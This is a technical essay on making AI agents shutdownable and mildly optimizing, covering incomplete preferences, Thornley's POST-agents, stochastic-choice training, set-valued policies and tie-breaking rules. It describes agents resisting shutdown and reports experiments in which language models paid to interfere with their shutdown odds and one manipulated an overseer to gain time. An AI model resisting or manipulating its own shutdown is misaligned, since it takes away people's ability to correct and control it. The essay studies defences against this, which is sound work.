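A far-sighted designer could still gain by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences, but Thornley showed that this depends on the offers the agent gets. Suppose choosing A is a mistake in half of cases, because B would have led to A+, and choosing B is a mistake in the other half, because A would have led to an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability p errs with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. Completing its preferences reduces these errors only if one case is more likely than the other. This argument removes a reason to complete the preferences but gives no reason to keep them incomplete, and Thornley conceded that an agent that follows the Caprice Rule may not mind completing them.

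Sticking to a plan in this way is called resolute choice. At the hospital's second offer, the agent's preferences permit both B and A, and it chooses B because of its earlier plan. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the choice then depends on the agent having once had A+. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it, and it plainly can. That seems right for engineering purposes, but it makes the agent's safety from money pumps depend on its records. The hospital's agent becomes vulnerable again if it restarts between the offers and loses its log.

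Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality is a choice rule that takes into account which plans were available earlier. At each decision, the agent finds the plans that strong maximality permits from that point on. It then discards any that are worse than another such plan that was available earlier, and it may follow any plan that remains. The agent never has to act against its current preferences, whereas a fully resolute agent sometimes does, because it carries out its original plan regardless.

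Petersen proves that an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences that follows this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed. The proof assumes that the agent knows the structure of the decisions ahead and that its preferences stay the same. If the agent plans afresh at every step, the probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. An agent that works backwards from its last decision, predicting its own later choices, does not need that condition. But it must make the comparison with earlier plans, because ordinary strong maximality is not enough for this kind of agent.

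### Does the permissible set shrink?

Avoiding the money pump in this way limits what the agent can choose later. Once the hospital has swapped A+ for B, the agent will always refuse A, even though it has a gap between A and B. An observer would think it preferred B. After many such refusals, the agent might behave as if it ranked every option. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for this shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

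For decisions that the agent can foresee, Petersen and Eric Chen offer an argument rather than a theorem. A mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water may permissibly plan to go to either. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay all along. Likewise, an agent that picks one of several permissible plans will look decided from then on, but might pick differently if it faced the same choice again.

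Petersen proves theorems about offers that the agent did not foresee. If the offers only open new routes to options it already knew about, its choice stays as free as before. If they bring new options, the set of options among which its choice is arbitrary can shrink, as it does when A turns up after the agent has given up A+. But Petersen also proves a limit on how far it can shrink. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, its choice is sure to stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if the two classes are heating plans and lighting plans, the best plan of each kind stays unranked against the other however many offers come.

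Petersen's limit requires comparability to be transitive, and the hospital's two scores break this condition. A plan with a safety of 0.97 and savings of 10 percent is worse than both the lights and A+, so the agent can compare it with each of them, but it cannot compare the lights with A+. The limit therefore often does not cover agents that apply maximality to several scores. Petersen also left out cases that combine unforeseen offers with chance events.

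Wentworth objected, in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that these results measure the wrong thing, because what matters for shutdown is the agent's actual behaviour. Suppose one permissible plan ends with people pressing an agent's off switch and another ends with the switch unpressed. If the agent picks the second plan, the operators gain nothing from the first having been permissible at the start. From then on, the agent acts just like one that prefers to keep running, which might include keeping the operators away from the switch.

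Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans beforehand is not sufficient for safe shutdown, but maintained that it is necessary. If only one outcome were permissible, the agent would mind any shift of probability away from it and would have a reason to interfere with the switch. Wentworth then proposed testing only the agent's behaviour. The agent should never spend resources to change whether the switch gets pressed. Guaranteeing this requires further conditions on the agent beyond Dynamic Strong Maximality.

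### Agents that do not care when they shut down

Thornley's proposal provides such conditions. A trajectory is roughly the whole "life" of an agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences only between same-length trajectories, hence the name. It may strongly prefer one ten-hour life to another, but it has a gap between any ten-hour life and any eleven-hour life, so it prefers neither, however much either is improved. Given a choice between the two, it chooses stochastically, sometimes taking one and sometimes the other.

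Thornley argues that such an agent would not toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown, because agents in the real world never choose between guaranteed lengths of life. Whatever they do, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and resisting only changes the odds. A competent agent won't assign any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

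Thornley adds the premise that an agent with no preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to change their odds. If you have no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you will not bribe the owner to bias it. Together with the gaps between lives of different lengths, this premise implies that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shorter and longer lives, a condition called Neutrality.

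Thornley's example is a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resisted shutdown, it would lose one paperclip but probably run for longer.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting scores 1.8 and allowing it scores 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately at each length. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both columns. This passes Wentworth's test even though the agent's goal is bad.

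The result depends on resisting shutdown making the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley argues that this nearly always holds, because resisting uses time and energy, but discusses some exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because the site is convenient. It might also take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips in that case. Designers can reduce both problems, but not remove them, by installing several off switches and making resistance require more resources.

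### Complete preferences in deployment

Neutrality often gives no verdict. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Earning now is better if shutdown comes early, by $1 to nothing, and waiting is better if it comes late, by $3 to $1. To settle such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it chooses X over Y whenever

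- Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y)

where uₗ is the expected utility if the agent's life has length l, and the sum runs over all the lengths that are possible. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent waits.

The sum needs a common scale, because a dollar in a short life and a dollar in a long one are not automatically comparable. Designers can set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries, such as an even chance of an extra dollar in a short life and an even chance of one in a long life. The agent is then indifferent to shifting utility between lengths at that rate, and the proof uses this indifference. If X has the larger total, we can take a slightly worse version of X and shift its utility between lengths until it beats Y at every length. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers this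 rearranged version to Y, and transitivity implies that it prefers X to Y.

Under Neutrality+, an agent ranks any two lotteries over the same lengths, and Thornley expects every choice in deployment to be between such lotteries. Thornley points out that the agent's preferences are therefore complete in deployment. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when it chooses between definite lengths and learns not to care about length.

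A POST-agent therefore avoids the difficulty of keeping options unranked, because it has hardly any unranked options in practice. It also loses the benefits of a permissible set. Unless there is a tie, it computes one best action, so a selector has nothing to choose between. If its goal were to minimize the hospital's electricity bill, it would switch off the ventilation in an occupied ward. The staff could then shut it down, which is the purpose of the design.

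Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also cause problems. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and either way it earns a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. Shutdown is 99 percent likely if it steals and 1 percent likely if it works, so the expected totals are $3 for stealing and $100 for working. A neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar ahead whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft, but this happens only after the agent has stolen.

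A neutral agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it receives good news, for example by building a robot that will protect it if a coin lands a certain way. This raises the average payoff of its longer lives without lowering the average for its shorter ones. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much in practice, since the agent would have to be able to bind itself and give something up to do so.

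### Training agents to choose stochastically

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025) tested a way to train such agents. The agents moved around small grids and collected coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

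The agents played runs in series, and the reward for collecting a coin in run i was

- λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant below 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, an agent that chooses the same length in the second run as in the first gets about 0.95 times the normal reward, and one that switches gets about 1.05 times the normal reward. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot deliberately alternate. Thornley and his co-authors prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as that length allows.

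Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, each for 2,048 series of 64 runs. The ordinary agents pressed the button nearly every time, while the agents trained with this reward pressed it about half the time. Both groups learned at about the same speed to collect nearly all they could in the run length they had chosen. The researchers conclude that the "shutdownability tax", the extra training that a shutdownable agent needs, is small.

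The usefulness score misses part of the loss in performance because it adjusts for length. An agent that takes the coin worth 3 in half its runs and the coin worth 2 in the others averages 2.5, while the ordinary agent averages 3, yet both get full marks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown. The grid results do not address this criticism, since they mainly measure how long training takes.

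The researchers also checked what happens without correcting for one length offering more reward than the other. They measured neutrality in bits, where 1 means an even split between two lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth anywhere from a tenth of the other to ten times as much. The 0.5 threshold is a fairly weak standard, since an agent that picks the same length 89 percent of the time scores about 0.5.

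These agents were simple lookup tables, trained and tested on the same grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks and settings the agents had not seen in training. On new grids, networks trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinarily trained networks scored 0. The more neutral networks were also 11 and 18 percent more useful than the ordinarily trained ones by the length-adjusted measure, perhaps because choosing randomly kept them from memorizing the training grids.

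The team also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between a good and a bad result in a short or a long run. On 500 new prompts, the average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost always avoided the bad results.

A harder test was whether the models would pay to influence their own shutdown, which they had not practised. In one prompt, a model writing a speech faces a 60 percent chance of early shutdown and a 40 percent chance of late shutdown, with scores of 4 and 9. It can change the odds to 30 and 70 percent, but the scores then drop to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 and lowers the score at each length, so a neutral agent would leave the odds alone. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results for 500 such prompts:

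| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59 percent |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1 percent |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53 percent |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0 percent |

This is progress, because the models learned from choices between guaranteed lengths and generalized to choices between odds. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero. Llama also generalized too broadly, and tended not to change the odds even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain time in 91 percent of cases before training and 47 percent after.

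How the trained models would behave in use depends on how an operator turns their probabilities into answers. Cullen and colleagues read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. If an operator sampled from them, Qwen would still give something up to interfere about 30 percent of the time. If the operator always took the most likely answer, Qwen would almost never interfere, but it would also give the same answer to a given prompt every time, so by Thornley's definition it would again have preferences between lengths.

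Language models are also poor at producing randomness when a prompt asks for it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models fail to sample from fairly simple distributions, and that models writing a multiple-choice question heavily favour C instead of spreading their choices evenly. The same models can reliably convert a random number from one distribution to another, so a designer who needs random choices would do better to supply a random number from outside the model.

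## What happens when permitted choices are repeated?

An agent can end up worse off over a series of choices even if it ranks every option. If its slack permits actions slightly worse than the best one, a selector that repeatedly chooses them loses a little value each time.

### Set-valued policies

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to every state, and its value V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it starting in s.

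A set-valued policy can allow several actions in a state, and an ordinary policy is compliant if it always picks from the allowed ones. Even small sets allow a huge number of compliant policies. With three permitted actions in each of 20 states, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

Suppose repairing the hospital's backup generator is worth 1 point whenever it happens, and each week the hospital can repair it or postpone the repair. If γ is 0.99 per week, repairing it now is worth 1 and repairing it next week is worth 0.99. Postponing therefore lowers the value by 0.01, so a proposer with a slack of 0.01 permits both actions. The next week the state is the same, so the proposer permits both again. A selector that always postpones never gets the generator repaired and loses the full 1 point, even though each choice lowers the value by no more than 0.01.

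### Why small losses add up

Let V*(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose every permitted action is within ε of the best, so V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε. This bound assumes that all later actions are optimal, but the selector may go on taking slightly worse ones.

Let V(s) be the value of the worst compliant policy, a the action it takes in s, and s′ the next state. Then

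- V*(s) − V(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + γ × E[V*(s′) − V(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states. The term in the first bracket is the loss from the present choice, which is at most ε. The rest is the discounted loss from all later choices. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ ε + γL, which gives

- L ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

Tang and colleagues prove the same bound by summing the series ε + γε + γ²ε + …. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The generator example reaches this bound, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

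A loss of 1 matters more when the optimal total is small. An agent that could earn 1 point every week has an optimal total of 100. If it earns 0.99 every week instead, its total is 99, which most people would accept. The generator's optimal total is only 1, so the same loss leaves it with nothing.

Designers can compensate by shrinking the slack. To keep the total loss below 0.01 at the same discount factor, they need a slack of 0.0001 per step. This is why the self-driving planner of Wray and colleagues used a smaller slack at each step than for the whole trip. The method is safe but can be stricter than necessary. It would forbid postponing the generator repair even once, although a week's delay reduces the value by exactly the 0.01 that the designers were willing to lose.

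### Guarantees for the worst compliant policy

Designers can instead limit the total loss and check all the sets together. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) introduced set-valued policies in this form in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, calling them "non-deterministic policies". They wanted software that advises doctors to be able to offer several treatments, with a guarantee that holds whichever ones the doctor chooses. They therefore defined the value of a set-valued policy as the value of its worst compliant policy, and required this to be at least (1 − ε) times the optimal value in every state.

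Finding the worst compliant policy is no harder than finding an optimal one. Milani Fard and Pineau remove the actions that are not permitted and reverse the sign of every reward. Any standard method can then find an optimal policy for the modified problem, which is the worst compliant policy under the original rewards.

A less demanding guarantee would need an assumption about the selector. The hospital's expected loss is just under 0.01 if it flips a fair coin each week to decide about the generator, but 1 if it always postpones. The permitted sets are the same in both cases, and a designer often does not know who or what will choose from them. A guarantee for the worst compliant policy also covers selectors that randomize or change their habits over time, since neither can do worse than the worst fixed policy, as Song and Marrero prove in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*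 (2026). It covers a hostile selector too, but only for damage that reduces the reward.

Permitting a suboptimal action in one state reduces the loss that can be allowed in others. Suppose the hospital makes two decisions in a row, each with a second-best action that loses 1 point, and it accepts a total loss of 1.5 points. It can permit the second-best action at either decision, but not at both. Milani Fard and Pineau give an example with the same structure, in which two set-valued policies each meet the limit but their union does not. So there may be no single largest permissible set, and designers have to decide which decisions should allow more choice.

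Milani Fard and Pineau searched for the policy with the most permitted actions in total. The running time of their two algorithms grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but one could handle real data from a depression treatment trial. The trial had up to four steps, and the researchers sorted patients into four levels of severity. At the second step, the policy permitted one treatment for each level with no slack, and 11 treatments across the four levels with a slack of 2 percent. The search took 1.4 seconds with no slack and two minutes with 2 percent.

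### Permissive controllers

Engineers who design controllers for robots and vehicles arrived at a similar idea for a different reason. They worried that an action might become unavailable while the machine was running, for example because something blocked a path. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) model the machine and its surroundings as two players in a game of chance. Their controller has a set-valued policy, which they call a "multi-strategy". A multi-strategy is sound only if every strategy that complies with it meets a fixed requirement whatever the surroundings do.

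In one example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in the way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. The controller can permit both directions at the start, but after a move east it permits only south, because that route already averages the full five moves.

Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty to each action that the controller forbids, and look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. A designer can therefore put a high penalty on forbidding an action that people are likely to need. The researchers also show that a controller can sometimes permit more by randomizing which set of actions it offers. In the hospital's pair of decisions, the agent could permit the second-best action always at the first decision and half the time at the second. The worst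 selector would then lose 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 on average, which equals the limit.

### Learning the sets from experience

These methods need a model of how the world responds to each action. Tang and colleagues wanted to learn the sets from experience alone, which exposed a circularity. Whether an action belongs in a set depends on what the selector may do later, and that depends on the later sets.

Using Q* avoids the circle by assuming that later choices are optimal, which is the assumption that failed for the generator. On a small grid world, Tang and colleagues found that sets built from Q* violated their own limit even when the slack was small, while offering only slightly more choice. Their algorithm instead evaluates each action assuming that the selector will make the worst permitted choices from then on.

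If no state can recur, the algorithm can work backwards from the end and there is exactly one answer, but if states can recur, there may be none. Suppose the hospital accepts a loss of 5 percent on the generator. If the agent permits only the repair, postponing once loses only 1 percent, so postponing should be permitted. But if the agent permits postponing, the selector may postpone forever, so postponing should be forbidden. Tang and colleagues describe a two-state problem with the same defect.

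One suggested remedy is to include history in the state, such as the number of earlier visits. An agent that counts weeks can permit five postponements, for a total loss of 4.9 percent, and then permit only the repair.

Tang and colleagues also applied their algorithm to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With a slack of 5 percent, half of the patient states had more than one permitted treatment. In some states, very high doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment, which would badly mislead a doctor who took "nearly equivalent" to mean that the treatments themselves were similar. The researchers suggest that these patients may have been so ill that either course led to a similar outcome.

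### When the model may be wrong

All these guarantees hold within one model of the world. Song and Marrero's method, published in November 2026, requires the same sets to keep losses small under every model that the designers consider plausible. They define the loss from state s as

- the maximum, over all plausible models M, of V*_M(s) − W_M(s)

where V*_M is the optimal value if M is true, and W_M is the value of the worst compliant policy if M is true.

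The comparison uses each model's own optimum as the benchmark. A fixed target, such as 20 more years of healthy life, would be impossible for a patient whose illness progresses quickly and easy for one whose illness does not. Comparing against each model's optimum measures only how far the chosen treatment falls short of the best one, given how the illness actually develops.

Both values also have to come from the same model. In one of Song and Marrero's examples, two actions have rewards ξ and ξ − 0.01, and ξ is known only to lie between 0.8 and 1. Permitting both actions reduces the reward by at most 0.01, whatever ξ is. Comparing the best action at ξ = 1 with the worst action at ξ = 0.8 would wrongly give a loss of 0.21.

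This more sensible measure is harder to compute. Song and Marrero prove two results about NP-hardness. An NP-hard problem is, roughly, at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general solution.

- If every reward and probability can vary independently within its own interval, it is NP-hard to find out whether some model breaks the limit. This is true even if the policy permits only one action per state. The proof translates a known hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, into a choice of uncertain probabilities.
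- It is NP-hard to find the best collection of permitted actions when some are more valuable to offer than others, even if the model is known exactly. Here the known hard problem is packing a knapsack. Each optional action has a cost in lost reward and a value to the user, and the loss limit is the size of the knapsack.

Song and Marrero therefore settle for a safe approximation. Their algorithm starts with a policy whose loss is provably within the limit. It then tries adding actions one at a time and keeps each one only if an upper bound on the loss stays within the limit. The sets it returns are safe under every model considered, but they may leave out other safe actions.

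### The hypertension study

Song and Marrero tested the method on treatment plans for high blood pressure. They used survey data representing 66.5 million American adults between 40 and 60 with no previous heart attack or stroke. For 34.5 million of them, the medical rules in the model allowed only one option, which was no treatment. The study concerns the other 32.0 million.

Each plan covers ten yearly decisions among up to 196 drug combinations. Nobody knows how a patient's blood pressure and cholesterol would develop without treatment, so the models cover a range of forecasts for each patient. The researchers set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. This measure counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less.

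| Result at a limit of 0.03 | Share of the 32.0 million adults |
| --- | --- |
| Certified plan with alternatives | 93.6 percent |
| Certified plan with one treatment throughout | 0.7 percent |
| Proof that no plan meets the limit | 3.4 percent |
| Unresolved | 2.2 percent |

Adults with certified alternatives had more than one permitted treatment in a median of 35 of the 60 combinations of year and health state. Under the central forecast, always picking the permitted treatment with the fewest drugs reduced quality-adjusted life-years by an average of 0.003, or about a day.

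Song and Marrero built plans that ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts. They used the same treatments and the same limit of 0.03, but measured losses only under the central forecast. They then checked the plans against the whole range of forecasts, and rejected a plan if any permitted series of choices could lose more than 0.03 under any forecast, starting from any year and any living health state. The plans met the limit for only 0.2 percent of the adults, though the other 99.8 percent may still have had good alternatives.

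This is a strict test, but most of the rejected plans failed it by a wide margin. For a patient who starts out healthy, the median largest loss was 0.30, ten times the limit. The forecasts vary widely: by the tenth year, the range for systolic blood pressure typically extends about 44 points above and below the central forecast. The best treatment can vary just as much, from few drugs for a patient at low risk to several for one at high risk. A set built around the central forecast contains treatments that are nearly the best for that forecast but may be far from the best at either end of the range. The construction also adds treatments until no more are permissible under the central forecast, so it leaves no deliberate margin for error.

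The 0.30 loss assumes the worst choices under the worst forecast tested, so doctors who used such a plan would probably lose much less. But the comparison shows that a loss limit gives little assurance if the model behind it may be wrong.

The 93.6 percent also depends on assumptions. The main analysis treats the effects of the drugs as known. Song and Marrero relaxed this assumption for a panel of 244 patients and required every permitted treatment to satisfy the medical rules under every model. For 233 of them, no treatment qualified in at least one combination of year and health state. Of the other 11, one had certified alternatives and ten remained unresolved. The study also relies on forecasts that vary together in a structured way. When rewards or probabilities varied independently in artificial problems with eight or more states, the method certified nothing. The researchers proved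 that no set-valued policy could meet the limit in 201 of 240 cases.

### From lost reward to harm

A limit on the average loss does not necessarily prevent serious harm. An average loss of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years could mean that every patient loses eleven days, or that one patient in a thousand loses 30 years.

Harm also accumulates. If the hospital draws one of its hundred permitted electricity plans at random each week, the probability of getting the harmful ventilation plan is 1 percent per draw. Over n independent draws, each with a probability p of harm, the probability of at least one harmful draw is

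- 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a risk has an independent 1 percent chance of occurring with each decision, the chance that it occurs at least once in 100 decisions is 63 percent. If those decisions are made over two years, a risk that looks acceptable for one decision is more likely than not to occur in that time.

The 63 percent figure assumes independent draws. A selector that always takes the first plan on an unchanging list picks the ventilation plan either every week or never. If the list was shuffled once at the start, the probability of any harm is only 1 percent, but that harm would be a hundred weeks without ventilation. The expected number of harmful weeks is one under either selector. Whether or not the decisions are independent, the probability of any harm is at most n × p, so a hospital can keep it to at most 1 percent over a hundred decisions by limiting the risk to 0.0001 per decision.

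Permissive controllers offer a more direct solution. Besides average rewards, Dräger and colleagues' method can handle limits on the probability of ever reaching certain states. The hospital could require that the probability of a ward losing its ventilation at any time in the year stay below 1 in 10,000, whichever permitted actions the selector takes. This kind of guarantee is suited to preventing harm because it covers the whole run and no saving can offset it. However, the model would have to include ventilation, but the hospital's agent has data only about bills.

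Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Suppose a ward has two fans, either of which supplies enough air, so it is safe to switch off either one but not both. If the agent's state records which fans are running, the agent will stop permitting the second to be switched off once the first is off. Both could be switched off if the state omits this information, or if two managers choose at the same time from separate lists, each of which is safe only if nobody uses the other.

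### Sets of whole plans

The agent could avoid bad combinations by returning a set of complete plans and having the selector pick one at the start. The proposer can then check each plan's total loss and total risk, including how its actions interact. For example, it would reject a plan that switches off both fans but allow a plan that switches off only one.

Returning a set of whole plans can also preserve more options. In the hospital's pair of decisions with a loss limit of 1.5, the agent can return three plans: the best action both times, the second-best action first, or the second-best action second. It excludes only the plan that takes the second-best action twice. A set-valued policy that treats the two decisions separately cannot do this, because permitting both actions at both decisions permits all four combinations.

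The main problem is the number of plans. With three permitted treatments in each of the 60 combinations of year and health state, there would be about 4 × 10^28 plans, too many for any doctor to read. The proposer has to shorten the list, and the rule it uses to do so determines much of the choice. Song and Marrero mention a 2026 method by Lutz and colleagues that prepares a small collection of complete policies and selects one after the true model becomes known. Song and Marrero's own method allows a new choice every year while the model is still unknown.

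Committing to a plan early keeps people from using what they learn later. If a patient develops a side effect in the third year, the doctor will want to change the treatment. But switching to the rest of another approved plan may not be safe, because the proposer checked each plan as a whole and didn't check combinations of them.

A compromise is to keep a set of complete plans and narrow it as choices are made. After each choice, the agent removes the plans that don't fit the choices so far and permits any next action that belongs to a remaining plan. In the pair of decisions, a selector that takes the second-best action first must take the best action next. The selector keeps some freedom, and no series of choices can exceed the limit. But the agent's state must now include its past choices, which makes the computation harder. As with the agent that avoids money pumps by remembering its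 earlier plans, the guarantee fails if the agent loses this record.

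## How does a tie-breaking rule bring optimization back?

The limits on total loss cover only losses that the agent's score measures. The hospital's score doesn't measure harm to patients, so once the agent has returned its hundred plans, their safety depends on the tie-breaking rule.

### Bits of selection

We can measure in bits how much a process narrows a list by taking the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the list shrinks, so halving a list takes one bit. The hospital's target narrows 10,000 plans to 100, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The selector then uses the tie-breaking rule to narrow the 100 plans to one. This takes another 6.6 bits, so the rule accounts for half of the selection.

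If the rule is "take the cheapest plan", the hospital gets the ventilation plan every time, just as it would have without the target. Picking a plan uniformly at random also takes 6.6 bits, but it selects the ventilation plan only 1 percent of the time. Bits measure only how much a process narrows the options, so we also need to know which properties it favours.

A stricter target would leave less for the tie-breaking rule to do. If only ten plans saved 20 percent or more, a target of 20 percent would use 10 bits of selection and leave 3.3 for the rule. But the ventilation plan, which saves 30 percent, would be one of the ten, and a random draw would now pick it 10 percent of the time.

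### How far a tie-breaker can push a second score

Suppose the tie-breaking rule picks the plan that staff can carry out fastest, and that speed is unrelated to savings. Suppose also that the speeds of the 100 plans are independent draws from a normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that one plan's speed is less than x standard deviations above the mean, then the probability that all 100 speeds are below that level is Φ(x)^100. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.9931, so the median speed of the fastest plan is about 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. Its average speed is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

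| Plans in the permissible set | Bits left to the tie-breaker | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.85 |

With half the bits, the tie-breaker gets about two thirds of the speed it could get by searching all 10,000 plans. A larger permissible set gives it more plans to choose from, so a designer who loosens the target to make the agent milder may only be changing which score the system optimizes hard.

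Whether a tie-breaking rule is dangerous depends on how its score relates to harm. For example, if speed and harm are jointly normal with correlation ρ, choosing the fastest of 100 plans raises expected harm by about 2.5ρ standard deviations, or about one standard deviation when ρ is 0.4.

The outcome can also jump when the slack changes. In the hospital's shortlist of four plans, safety ranks first and the highest savings break ties. The system dims the lights when the safety slack is below 0.01, lowers the heating from 0.01, and switches to the ventilation plan at 0.29. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) describes an extreme case, for an algorithm that maximizes the smallest component of a vector before moving on to the others. The options form a "good" and a "bad" line segment. The algorithm stays on the good segment, where the largest component is 1, if it solves its first step exactly,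 but with any tolerance in that step it can end up on the bad one, where the largest component is only 1/2.

### Replacing two scores with one

Using a second score only to break ties sounds gentler than adding it to the first. But for a finite list of options the two methods give the same result, provided the second score has a small enough weight. Let u be the main score and v the tie-breaking score. For every small enough ε above 0:

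- the options that maximize u + εv are exactly those that maximize v among the options that maximize u.

The proof is short.

1. Let δ be the gap between the best value of u and the next best, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values of v. Choose ε so that εD is less than δ.
2. Compare an option that has the best u with one that does not. The former leads by at least δ on u, and the latter can make up at most εD through v. Since εD is less than δ, an option with a lower u never wins.
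3. The options with the best u all have the same u, so the one with the highest v has the highest total.

If every option ties on u, step 3 alone is enough. If δ is the smallest gap between any two different values of u, the same ε works for every menu drawn from the list.

In the hospital example, let u be 1 if a plan meets the target and 0 if it does not, and let v be the percentage saved, from 0 to 30. With ε = 0.01, the ventilation plan scores 1.30, the heating plan 1.19 and the lighting plan 1.10, while a plan that saves 9 percent scores 0.09. The system would behave exactly like one that maximizes a single number, even though an engineer who read the code would see a modest target and a line that breaks ties. Lowering ε to a millionth would not change any of the system's choices.

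The equivalence can fail when options vary continuously. Suppose an agent can choose any x between 0 and 1, with u = −x² and v = x. Only x = 0 maximizes u, so there is no tie to break. But u + εv is highest at x = ε/2, which is above 0 however small the positive weight ε is. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), which concerns robot motion, shows that no fixed weights guarantee the right answer for continuous costs. But *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), which concerns economic exchange, proves that as ε approaches 0, any limit of the maximizers of u + εv solves the original two-step problem. For linear problems, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) replaces ranked objectives with a weighted sum, because a solver needs to check only finitely many directions.

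The two methods also differ on gambles. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the hospital's target but saves 5 percentage points more than any other plan. With ε = 0.01, the agent that adds the scores gives up about 0.0001 and gains about 0.05, so it takes the gamble. The two-step agent refuses because the plan's expected u is slightly lower. For any fixed ε, the two agents will still disagree about some possible gamble. But the two-step agent is still an optimizer. By a 1954 theorem of Hausner's, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on, it maximizes a list of expected utilities in order instead of a single one.

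### Does any tie-breaker create a maximizer?

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* raised a similar objection about agents with preferential gaps. On this view, such an agent lacks only a simple function to break ties between options it is already almost indifferent about. Any such function would make it an expected utility maximizer again, and the designers' choice of function would hardly matter.

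The equivalence above largely supports the objection for an agent that really is indifferent, but a preferential gap is not near-indifference. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. This pattern is a preferential gap, and they argue that only preferences without it already amount to maximizing a utility function.

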